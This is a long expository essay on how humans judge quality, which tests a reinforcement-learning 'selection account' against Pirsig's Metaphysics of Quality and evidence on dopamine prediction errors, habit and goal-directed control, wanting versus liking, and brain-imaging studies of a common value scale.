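# How humans assign value to things: behaviour selection and judgements of quality

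## Judgements of quality and the claim to be tested

A judgement of quality is a verdict that something is good or bad, or better or worse than another thing, usually as a thing of its kind: a good wine, a clumsy proof, a better plan than last week's. People make such judgements all day, mostly without effort, and the goodness seems to them to belong to the wine or the proof rather than to the person judging. Philosophers have long argued over whether it does. Psychologists and neuroscientists can ask instead where the judgements come from. One answer, the selection account, grew out of research on how animals and machines learn to choose. According to this account, judgements of quality come from the brain's system for selecting what to do, attend to and think next.

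### Liking, wanting, choosing and judging good

Suppose a woman in a café tastes a plain filter coffee and a sweet milky one, and says the filter coffee is better. She hasn't said that she enjoyed it more, that she would be glad of another cup, or that she would order it over the other, though most listeners would assume all three and may be right.

Liking a coffee is enjoying it while drinking it, wanting it is feeling drawn to get it, choosing it is settling on it over another, and judging it good is concluding that it is good. The four usually occur together, but any of them can be absent. Suppose a woman thinks filter coffee is better than milky coffee. She may still like the milky coffee more because her grandmother made it that way. She may want a third cup in the afternoon and get hardly any pleasure from it (neuroscientists have also separated wanting from liking in the laboratory).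 She may choose the coffee she likes less because it costs half as much. At midnight she may want neither and choose neither, without having changed her mind about which is better.

The verdict also differs from the rest in how people disagree about it. A friend can say he prefers the milky one without contradicting her, but if he says it is better, he does contradict her, and they may start to argue about who is wrong.

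These distinctions matter for reading the evidence because experimenters tend to measure one of the four and call it "value". In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2023) cites work in which people's earlier experience of reward determined how much they were willing to pay for things. This finding is about choice, and though it may well bear on judgement too, that connection needs a further argument.

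### Reward and learned value

Defenders of the selection account take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by interacting with its surroundings. The field distinguishes reward from value. Reward is how desirable a state, or an action taken in that state, is in itself. Value is the total future reward the agent can expect from that point on, given how it behaves (its "policy"), with later reward counting for less.

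Haas explains the difference with a cup of coffee. Drinking it is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, and yet grinding has value, because it is a necessary step on the way to the drink. In symbols, the value of taking a step is

$V = E[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,]$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the step itself, $r_1$ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and $E$ marks an average over what might happen. Put the reward for drinking at 10, the reward for grinding and for brewing at 0, and the discount at 0.9. Drinking is then worth 10, brewing 9 and grinding 8.1. If the kettle breaks, grinding is worth nothing, though the beans smell as they did before. It is also worth nothing to someone who always grinds her beans and then leaves for work without brewing them. Learned value therefore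 attaches to a step within a way of behaving, and an agent has to work it out from experience; the rule by which it does so comes in the next section.

Haas uses "valuation" for the mind's continual assignment of reward and value to sensations, objects, actions and moods. She calls this process subpersonal, meaning that it is a mechanism inside the person rather than something the person does. On her account, value depends on the agent, the goal and the occasion. For example, coffee is valuable first thing in the morning to someone who wants a productive day, but not late at night to someone who wants to sleep.

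This last feature makes it hard to derive judgements of quality directly from valuations. The value of the coffee falls between breakfast and midnight, but the woman's opinion of it does not. A defender of the selection account therefore has to say which valuation her judgement draws on. It might be an average over many occasions, or the value the coffee has for someone whose current goal is to taste coffee.

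### The four premises

The selection account is easier to test in pieces. It consists of four premises:

1. *Selection.* A brain must constantly select among competing actions, thoughts and objects of attention.
2. *Valuation.* It does so by assigning them learned values.
3. *Experience.* Those assignments are what people experience as things being good or bad.
4. *Sufficiency.* People build their considered judgements of quality from such assignments, with no other evaluative ingredient.

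The order is one of increasing risk.

People clearly have to select among actions. In Hanik's (2010) master's thesis, a dialogue titled *The Philosophical Implications of Evolutionary Biology*, two walkers reach a fork in a snowy path. One way leads home quickly and the other has better scenery. The wish to be warm competes with the wish to see the view, and a walker can act on only one of them because he has one body. It is less clear that thought and attention require selection, since a brain does many things in parallel. Haas argues that selecting among alternatives is a problem at every stage of mental processing, from sensation to action. If she has overstated this, the account could still apply to actions such as ordering coffee, but it would explain less about why a tune seems good to someone who hears it without acting on it.

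Even if brains have to select constantly, they might do so without values. An animal could follow a fixed order of priority (flee, then drink, then eat), repeat whatever it did last time, or attend to whatever is brightest. Haas cites evidence that reward guides attention more precisely than either location or salience does, but she writes that the evolved mind is messy and that some of its capacities probably do not rely on valuation in any interesting sense. Her claim is therefore not universal, and she says that even this modest version would be defeated by a meaningful number of cases in which valuation plays no part in selection. Another possibility is that people choose first and assign value afterwards.

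Even if brains select by learned value, nothing yet follows about how anything feels. In binocular rivalry, one of Haas's examples, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer sees the two alternate. Viewers tend to see the picture associated with reward first, or for longer, and when one picture is associated with punishment they tend to see the other. So valuation has apparently helped to settle what they see, but the result does not depend on whether the winning picture looked any better to them. Many valuations may likewise involve no feeling that something is good. Perhaps that feeling comes from the system behind liking and has little to do with learned value. Haas says only, in a note, that subpersonal valuation "very likely plays a role" in people's experiences of value. The selection account goes beyond her in claiming that this valuation is what people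 experience.

The sufficiency premise can be false even if everything before it is true. It allows that a critic needs hearing, memory, and the concept of a fugue before she can call a fugue good, since none of these is evaluative. It rules out a further source of evaluation, such as a grasp of what the fugue *deserves*, whether or not anyone's valuation system responds to it. The woman who prefers the milky coffee but calls the filter coffee better seems to be using such a source, applying a standard that conflicts with her own liking.

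A defender can reply that standards are also things people have learned to value. That may be true, but the same reply can be made in every case, which should worry anyone who uses it. Hanik, who states the selection account bluntly (something is good if it brings about what we desire), imagines a person who gets an electric shock with each bite of a delicious cake. If she stops eating, her desire to avoid pain was stronger. If she carries on, her desire for cake was. Hanik regards this as the same process with different placeholders, and he is right, but it means that neither outcome could have counted against his account. Haas sees the same danger in the view that evaluation comes before everything else in the mind, because the view becomes hard to test once any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of reward. The solution is to measure what a thing is worth to a person separately from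 the verdict that its worth is supposed to explain.

### Pirsig's view of Quality

Robert Pirsig, the American author of *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, concluded that people recognise quality before they do the kind of thinking that produces definitions. *Robert Pirsig & His Metaphysics of Quality* (McWatt, 2017) recounts that in 1959 he was teaching English at Montana State College under a contract that obliged him to teach quality, but the college had not made clear what it meant by the word. Teachers had been passing and failing students on quality for centuries without a workable definition of it. Yet according to Shortform's study guide *How Do You Define Quality?*, his composition class mostly agreed on which papers had it, so people could evidently recognise quality without being able to define it.

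Pirsig makes his best case for this in his second novel, *Lila* (1991). He argues that someone who sits on a hot stove immediately finds himself in a situation he cannot doubt is bad, before he has thought of the stove, the heat or himself. That badness makes him swear a moment later. Pirsig insists that this low value is itself an experience, "not a judgment about an experience", and that anyone who repeats the test will get the same result. By the standards of empiricism, then, value is as well attested as anything can be, and better attested than the stove, which the sitter has to infer. Pirsig adds that the value lies between the stove and the sitter and belongs to neither, and that thought later constructs both from it. A passage quoted in the blog essay *An Introduction to Pirsig's Lila* (2007) goes further and argues that a thing without value would not stand out from anything else,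 and so the value creates the thing.

Two claims here need different kinds of support. The psychological claim is that people register good and bad before they sort their experience into objects and selves. The metaphysical claim is that value is more basic than objects and selves. Someone can accept the psychological claim and reject the metaphysical one, because people need not become aware of things in the order in which they exist. For example, people often hear a noise before they realise that a lorry made it, even though the lorry existed before the noise.

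The stove is also the example most favourable to Pirsig's claim. Nobody finds a proof elegant before following it, and following it takes concepts. Pirsig could answer that readers see the elegance as soon as they understand the proof, without further deliberation, and mathematicians do seem to describe it this way. But at least for proofs, a lot of intellectual work still comes before the value appears.

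In a passage of *Lila* that McWatt (2001) quotes in *A Review of John Beasley's "Understanding Quality"*, Pirsig mocks the idea that values come from some "lower" centre in the brain. He says that nobody has clearly identified the place or given a person a new value by inserting one there. He adds that nobody has shown that a lobotomised patient makes a better scientist because his decisions are now "value-free".

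### What evidence could separate the two views

Part of that jibe now looks wrong, because brain damage can take away the capacity to value. Embodied Philosophy's *Zen and the Art of Science* discusses Pirsig's ideas alongside the patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who had lost much of their emotion but kept normal or better IQs. One of them, Elliot, could not assign different values to different options, and Damasio described his decision-making landscape as "hopelessly flat". This left Elliot unable to decide what to do, rather than turning him into Pirsig's value-free super-scientist. His case therefore supports the point that mattered most to Pirsig, that inquiry without values would get nowhere.

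Further cases of this kind would not refute the metaphysical claim either. Pirsig could treat the brain as one more thing that thought has constructed out of value, and describe Elliot's injury in those terms. He argued along similar lines in *Subjects, Objects, Data and Values*, a 1995 conference paper about Einstein's quarrel with the physicist Niels Bohr. No experiment can show whether an external reality exists, he wrote, because people with different metaphysical systems will each explain the result in their own way. He was not discussing values in the brain, but the same reasoning applies to them, and it protects the neuroscientist's view from refutation as much as Pirsig's. A neuroscientist who finds the circuit behind every judgement of quality will not have shown that value is nothing more than the circuit.

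The feeling of immediacy cannot decide the matter either, because both views lead us to expect it. Pirsig's readers may take it as a sign that they are meeting Quality directly. But if valuation is subpersonal, a person would be aware of its results and not of the process, so the goodness of the coffee would seem simply to be there. The two views come closer still in Pirsig's first book, where he remarks, in Shortform's paraphrase, that the simplest way to think about Quality is as an organism's response to its environment, which a defender of the selection account could accept.

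Timing offers a better test of Pirsig's psychological claim. If the claim holds in general, and not just for burns, the brain should register how good a thing is before identifying it, and beliefs about the thing should not affect that early response. If the value of a sip instead depends from the start on recognising it as coffee, or on having seen the label, then knowledge of the object comes before judgement of its quality.

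Interventions test the selection account more strictly. An experimenter could change how much the woman in the café values the filter coffee, by pairing it with nausea or with money, without changing anything she knows about it, and then ask her again which of the two coffees is better. If learned value is the only evaluative ingredient in her judgement, the judgement should change, though perhaps slowly, since years of earlier cups also count. If she stops wanting and ordering the filter coffee but still calls it the better one, however long the training lasts, then something besides learned value is sustaining her judgement.

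## How a brain selects behaviour by learned value

Pairing the filter coffee with nausea tests the selection account only if the woman's brain gives the coffee a learned value and that value influences what she does. Neither condition is obviously true, because brains could have relied solely on reflexes and fixed priorities, and to some extent they do rely on them.

A brain does at least have to select when two processes need something that only one can have. The woman's eyes pick up fine detail only near the centre of her gaze, so she can't inspect the cakes while she reads the menu. She can also keep only a few things in mind at once. Breathing, digesting and hearing the music don't compete for any of this, and her brain manages them at the same time. So the first premise is safe for action and gaze, fairly safe for attention and deliberate thought, and probably false for much of what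 a brain does in the background.

Choosing well is hard when the result of a choice comes late. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat takes a wrong turn but doesn't reach a dead end until many steps later, after several other turns, so it can't tell which turn was the mistake. If each junction had a value reflecting how much food the rat could expect from there on, a wrong turn would show up at once as a drop in value. The rat would still need a way to get those values.

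### Learning values from prediction errors

In an example that Haas takes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a forecaster estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. On Monday she says 90%, and on Tuesday 60%. Tuesday's forecast is based on more information, so she can start lowering her Monday forecasts for similar weeks without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed with Andrew Barto in the 1980s, applies this idea to reward. Each time an agent moves from one state to the next, it corrects the value of the state it has just left:

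$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$

Here $s$ is the state the agent leaves and $s'$ is the state it enters. $V(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of the value of $s$, and the arrow means that the expression on the right replaces that estimate. The agent receives the reward $r$ on the way, and $\gamma$ is the discount from the definition of value. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before the move. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is used to correct the estimate.

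Suppose a woman has just bought her first grinder and doesn't know what grinding, brewing or drinking is worth, so all three values start at 0. As before, the reward is 10 for drinking and 0 for the other steps, and the discount is 0.9. Nothing of value follows the drink, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first morning, grinding and brewing produce no error, because each leads to a step with a value of 0. Drinking brings 10 where she expected 0, and half of that error raises its value to 5. On the second morning, brewing leads to a step worth 5, which the discount reduces to 4.5, and half of that gives brewing a value of 2.25. The value of grinding first rises above 0 on the third morning.

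| After | Grind | Brew | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 passes | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 passes | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| many passes | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The values settle at 8.1, 9 and 10, the same values that the definition of value gives directly. She never had to remember a whole morning, because each correction used only two neighbouring steps.

A loss of value spreads back to earlier steps just as slowly as a gain. If the coffee becomes worth 0 to her, the value of drinking falls to 5 after the first bad cup, but the value of grinding stays at 8.1 until the third morning, when it begins to fall.

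To act on these values she needs a way of comparing them. Researchers often assume a logistic rule, under which the chance of choosing option A over option B is

$P(A) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$

where $\beta$ is her sensitivity to differences in value. Let grinding be worth 8.1 and buying a cup on the way to work be worth 6. With a sensitivity of 0.5 she grinds about 74% of the time. With a sensitivity of 0 she might as well toss a coin, and with a sensitivity of 2 she grinds on more than 98% of mornings.

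A little randomness helps her learn. After three passes, she still values grinding at 1.01 and would choose it over the bought cup only about 8% of the time. If she always chose the option with the higher value, she would never grind again and never find out that grinding is worth 8.1.

### Dopamine and prediction error

The best-known evidence that brains learn in something like this way comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, across wide areas of the brain. Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and by then the neurons fired after the light and did not respond to the juice.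 When the juice did not come, their firing dropped well below its resting rate at exactly the time the juice was due, more than a second after the light, although nothing else marked that moment.

The temporal-difference rule produces the same pattern. An untrained monkey doesn't expect juice, so getting it produces a positive error. Once the light has acquired the value of the coming juice, the juice is fully predicted and the error is zero. The light still produces a positive error, because nothing predicted it. If no juice follows the light, the monkey gets less than it expected and the error is negative. Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons signal prediction errors for reward. They suggested that other parts of the brain could use the signal both to learn values and to choose actions.

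Only 55 to 80% of the neurons responded in this way. The neurons also responded to novel stimuli, usually for just a few presentations, and very few responded to cues for unpleasant events. Their bursts did not distinguish a morsel of apple from a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal that learned from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other parts of the brain presumably keep track of which reward it was.

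An intervention can show that the bursts cause learning, which recordings can't. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it will learn nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is already predicted and there is no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons, after which the rats learned about the added cue. Other experimenters have inhibited the neurons and produced the effects of a disappointing outcome.

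Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Yet they expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account greatly or to abandon it. One reason is that dopamine seems to help animals learn about more than value. Dopamine neurons can respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are worth about the same, and dopamine also contributes to learning that involves no reward. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues gave animals a reward first and a cue afterwards. The animals normally learned to associate the two, but not when the experimenters inhibited dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue. The cue had not become unpleasant or unnoticeable, so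 Seitz and colleagues suggest that dopamine carries a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

Another challenge is to the temporal-difference rule, in which an animal learns what follows a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that the animal starts from the reward and looks back for whatever preceded it more often than chance would allow. They ran eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should be largest at the beginning and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but it grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth was not just due to slowly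 discovering that sugar is good.

The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* objects that temporal-difference learning is a broad class of models and that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) illustrated this objection with an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour meant a 75% chance of water, then gave some of them extra water without warning. These mice licked less at the odour than before, and their dopamine response to it fell. Other mice got the same extra water, but a second odour signalled it. They kept licking at the first odour, and their dopamine response to it fell less.

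The backward-looking theory does not easily explain this result, since the original odour preceded half of the rewards in both groups. The temporal-difference rule can explain it, because unannounced water makes waiting itself more valuable, so moving from waiting to the odour is less of an improvement. But Qian and colleagues had to choose a suitable way of representing the time between trials, and some common choices failed. Being able to choose the representation makes the rule harder to refute. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) suggests that the mice may have treated both odours as a single signal for water. This would fit the backward-looking theory, since some version of that signal still preceded every reward.

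The effect of reward timing is harder to reconcile with the rule. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to associate a tone with sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 pairings on average before they began licking in response to the tone. With ten minutes between trials they needed about nine, so both groups learned after roughly the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared in about a tenth as many trials with the longer gap. The rule can accommodate these results if $\alpha$ rises in proportion to the gap between rewards, but it gives no reason to expect that $\alpha$ would.

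Most of these results don't rule out the selection account, because every theory in the dispute accepts that animals learn which cues lead to reward and act on what they have learned. The second premise depends on a more specific claim, that brains store an estimate of future reward and use it to select behaviour. The bursts fit that claim well but don't establish it, and some researchers doubt that brains compute value at all.

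### Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed control

If brains assign values, they probably do so in more than one way. Many neuroscientists distinguish three systems that can control behaviour. These systems may share parts of the brain, and nobody is sure there are exactly three.

The Pavlovian system produces a small set of evolved responses, such as approaching signs of food and withdrawing from signs of danger. Animals can learn new triggers for these responses, but the responses are hard to change. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams showed pigeons a light before giving them grain, but withheld the grain if a pigeon pecked the light. The pigeons still pecked it on many trials.

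The habit system can attach value to almost any action. It learns these values by trial and error, as in the coffee example, and stores them. When the situation recurs, it uses the stored value without predicting what the action will lead to. Someone who drives the usual route to work on a day off is probably relying on this system.

In goal-directed control, the animal predicts what an action will bring about and evaluates that outcome by its current needs. This takes more work, but it lets the animal change its behaviour as soon as the outcome loses its value.

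The last two systems can produce identical behaviour for months. To separate them, an experimenter changes the value of the outcome and watches whether the behaviour changes before the animal can learn anything new about the action. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this in 1981 with rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets. They gave the rats pellets away from the lever and then made the rats ill, so that they stopped eating the pellets. They then let the rats press the lever again, but delivered no pellets. They had to withhold the pellets because a rat that pressed and got a sickening pellet could learn from the prediction error, which would weaken even a habit.

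The rats pressed less than rats that had fallen ill after eating a different food. They had evidently put together that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. A stored value for pressing would have stayed high. Adams reported a year later that the effect depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the illness, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Researchers have found it harder to create habits in people by long training.

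The simple temporal-difference rule describes the habit system better than it describes the goal-directed system, but the brain does not separate the two cleanly. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, devaluing a particular reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it. A signal that depended only on stored values would not change so fast.

The nausea experiment in the café is a devaluation test with an added question about quality. The experimenter needs a separate measure for each system, because the woman might keep ordering filter coffee out of habit while her goal-directed system already rates it as disgusting. If he measured the coffee's value to her only by her orders, he would conclude that it hadn't changed, and could then learn nothing from her verdict on its quality.

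### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, played a leading part in changing researchers' view that dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. He used facial reactions to measure pleasure separately from how hard an animal worked for something. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies make similar faces.

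In 1989, Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips at sugar just as before. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge later injected amphetamine into rats' nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that receives many dopamine fibres, to raise dopamine there. A cue for sugar then made the rats press a lever for it much more, but their reactions to its taste showed no more pleasure than before.

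Liking depends on other chemistry. Susana Peciña and Berridge found a spot of roughly a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens where an opioid drug increased the lip-licking. Elsewhere in the region, the same drug made rats eat more, but they didn't appear to enjoy the food more. So these experimenters could separately change how much rats pursued sugar and how much they liked it.

Wanting can also differ from learned value. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated the water and learned to turn away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, though the water had always tasted disgusting to them. Under the temporal-difference rule, the lever's value would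 have stayed low until the rats tasted the water again. Berridge concludes that the brain works out wanting afresh from what the animal has learned and the current state of its body.

We can observe a rat's facial reaction but can't check whether the rat feels pleasure, so Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means only the reaction. But if people are built in a similar way, the prediction error that teaches the woman to pursue coffee is distinct from her enjoyment of it, and anyone defending the selection account has to explain which of them makes the coffee seem good.

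### Selection in perception, attention and memory

So far the evidence has mostly concerned animals choosing what to do. Haas claims much more broadly that valuation serves to solve the selection problem wherever it occurs in the mind. She doesn't equate valuation with selection, and valuation need not happen at the moment of selection, because values from earlier experience can carry over. Her argument is that the reward system influences selection in many kinds of mental processing, and that selection goes wrong when disease damages this system.

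Binocular rivalry is Haas's most striking example, because the viewer does not seem to be choosing anything. She finds the effect of punishment especially telling, because it makes viewers tend to see the other picture. Reward and punishment thus have opposite effects, as they would if the brain treated one picture as better than the other. If reward merely marked a picture as important, punishment should do the same, since a picture linked to punishment is also worth noticing. She argues that these opposite effects would not be expected under predictive processing, the theory that the brain mainly tries to minimise errors in its predictions about the world, and that the theory has difficulty explaining them even in hindsight.

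Viewers usually report what they see by pressing buttons, and they may be more inclined to report a picture that has earned them money. Eye movements that automatically follow whichever picture the viewer sees would be better evidence, because they are hard to fake.

Haas finds a similar pattern in prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter. People remember better when money depends on it. If valuation is responsible, patients with Parkinson's disease, who lose cells in the reward system, should do worse. Most of the studies she cites found that they do. But Parkinson's also impairs planning and concentration, and either impairment could make someone forget to post a letter.

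Haas uses this evidence to defend what she calls the weaker thesis. It holds that the mind represents how things are and also constantly assesses them as better or worse, and that these assessments guide selection across much of mental life. She compares the thesis to the claim that lots of swans are white, which a few black swans would not refute.

She accepts neither version of the stronger thesis. The first is that valuation guides all selection in the mind. No amount of evidence could establish that, a single exception would refute it, and she expects exceptions. The second is that evaluation is prior to perception, thought and movement, so that people have the memories and beliefs they do because of what their minds assessed as better or worse.

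She sees the appeal of this second version, which might explain, for instance, why people remember shocking events in such detail. After a shock it is unclear which details will matter later, so it would be useful to remember them all. But she thinks this version is too hard to test. She adds that theories that try to explain the whole mind by one process often become less informative as they expand, and sometimes lead their supporters to discount awkward evidence.

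### Selection that seems to owe nothing to value

Not all behaviour is selected by learned value. A fish has two large neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of its hindbrain. A sudden sound or touch on the left makes the left cell fire, and one impulse from it is enough to bend the fish away to the right. Each cell also inhibits the other, so the fish doesn't try to turn both ways. The cell that fires first selects the direction of escape. The fish doesn't compare the value of left and right, though one could say that evolution has given escape a value.

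In other cases, value explains only part of a choice. It can explain why a shopper takes tomatoes rather than soup, but not why she takes one of two identical tins of tomatoes over the other. She values the tins equally, so the logistic rule gives each a 50% chance. Perhaps she takes the one nearer her hand.

Even in binocular rivalry, the two pictures alternate when neither has ever earned the viewer a reward, and the one with higher contrast tends to dominate. Most vision scientists explain the alternation by competing groups of neurons that inhibit each other and gradually respond less. Reward seems to influence a process that would happen without it. The same may be true of many of Haas's other examples, because experiments that add money to a task show that reward can influence selection, but not that selection normally depends on it. Her evidence from patients is meant to show this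 dependence, but it is weakened by the fact that their illnesses affect more than valuation.

Language provides harder cases. Someone who hears that a man sat on the bank and watched the boats will take "bank" to mean the side of a river. Her brain has selected this meaning apparently because the boats make it more likely, and it makes no difference whether she prefers rivers to money. If a defender replies that her brain values getting the meaning right, and counts every successful selection as valuing success, the weaker thesis becomes as hard to test as the priority claim that Haas rejects. A more useful test would be to pay listeners whenever a sentence turned out to be about money, and see whether they began to misunderstand the ones about rivers. If they did, reward would have influenced which meaning they selected, but this wouldn't show that it does so when nobody is paying.

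## Whether value comes before choice

Reward can influence what a brain selects even if the brain never puts a value on the options. The second, more definite premise of the selection account is that a brain first assigns learned values to its options and then selects by those values. Economists have long described choice as if it worked this way. Since the late 1990s, neuroscientists have looked for these values in the brain, and some now doubt that brains normally compute any.

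### The evidence for a common scale

A traveller with five pounds can buy a sandwich or a magazine. She can't choose between them by counting, as she could between one sandwich and two. If her brain valued both on a single scale, she could take whichever came out higher. Researchers call such a scale a common currency.

One argument for such a scale is that it saves effort. Twenty kinds of goods make 190 pairs. If a brain stored an exchange rate for every pair, it would have to revise 19 of them whenever one good lost its appeal. With a common scale, it would store 20 values and revise only one. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this kind of reasoning the "How else?" argument. It shows that a common scale would be useful, but not that brains have one.

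Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, reviewed brain-scanning studies and placed the scale in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They also described a strict test. If activity in that region measures value, two rewards that a person wants equally should produce equal activity, however different they are.

Most of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel (2007), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Encodes Willingness to Pay in Everyday Economic Transactions*, scanned hungry people while they bid real money for the right to eat various foods. Each person named the most she would pay, and the experimenters then drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than her bid, she bought the food at that price, and otherwise she got nothing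 and paid nothing. This gave her a reason to bid honestly, because she could miss a food at a price she would have accepted if she bid too low, or overpay if she bid too high.

Plassmann and colleagues let people set their own bids for food on some trials and told them what to bid on others. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which researchers often treat as part of the ventromedial region, rose with what a food was worth to the bidder, and did so more when people set the bid themselves. People saw tasty-looking food on both kinds of trial, so the sight of it can't fully explain the activity.

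Chib and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, looked for a region that does this for different kinds of goods. In their first experiment, nineteen people stated what they would pay for various snacks, trinkets and monetary gambles. They then made real choices in the scanner, each between one of these items and a fixed alternative. In a single area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity rose with the amount a person would pay for the item, in all three categories. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review sceptical of the common scale, describes a study that comes closer to meeting Levy and Glimcher's strict test. People in that study could trade money for a look at attractive faces, and activity in the back part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the rate at which they traded.

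Even so, a spot in the brain that responds to both food and money may not represent their value on one scale. It contains many thousands of neurons, and some could respond to food while others respond to money. Researchers check for this by training a computer program to recognise value from the fine pattern of activity in one condition, then testing it in another. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, presented lotteries either on a screen or aloud. A program trained on brain activity from the lotteries people saw could identify the value of the ones they heard. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation of rewards and punishments* cites two earlier studies in which programs predicted value or preference across different kinds of goods.

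Scanning studies tend to be small, so it helps to pool them. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 studies with 3,857 participants. Of the studies that reported activity rising with value, 56% found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whereas only 16% of those that reported activity falling with value found it there. The region responded to money and to basic rewards such as juice, both when people faced a decision and when they received the outcome. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex further to the side, responded to both large rewards and large penalties, which suggests that its activity reflects salience, or how much something matters, whether good or bad.

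Only penalties can separate value from salience, and just 37 of the pooled studies had usable results for them. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* reports an experiment that used both rewards and punishments with 18 people. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value but not salience, while activity in the ventral striatum, the other region that Bartra and colleagues had linked to value, tracked both.

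The signal also appears when people aren't asked to choose. In 2009, Maël Lebreton and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, houses and paintings, and had them judge either how pleasant each picture was or how old the thing in it was. After the scan, people saw the pictures in pairs and picked the one they preferred. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and a few other regions during the scan matched these later preferences, even while people were estimating ages. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports a similar match between people's preference rankings and their brain activity as they viewed four categories of goods. So people's brains seem to register how much they like a thing even when they have no decision to make about it. This must be true if the selection account is to explain why a painting looks good to someone who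 isn't buying it.

A scan can't show that choices depend on the signal, so experimenters have silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in rats. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced its inner part while rats chose between goods, and the rats chose as before. The silencing evidently worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a different task, in which each reward took more effort than the last. Silencing the outer part in an earlier experiment had made no difference to choices either. But Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, used another economic task and found that rats did need a nearby part of the orbitofrontal cortex, along with a connected part of the striatum. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that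 in primates, electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt choices between goods. So the region can matter for such choices, but rats, at least, can make some of them with a large part of it silenced.

### The case against value as the default

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains can compute value when they have to but usually choose in other ways. They define value as a single number for the worth of one item. The number would have to be cardinal, measuring how much better coffee is than tea and not just ranking them. The number for coffee would also have to be independent of what else was on offer.

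A number of this kind is closer to reward than to learned value, which is the total reward to come. But an agent that expects a coffee now and a warm house later can add the two only if both are on one scale. If brains have no such scale, the usual account of learned value is doubtful too.

Consistent choices don't establish that a chooser computes values. Hayden and Niv cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry. Economists can accept an "as if" account of choice, but neuroscientists who claim to have found value in the brain need to show that the brain actually computes it.

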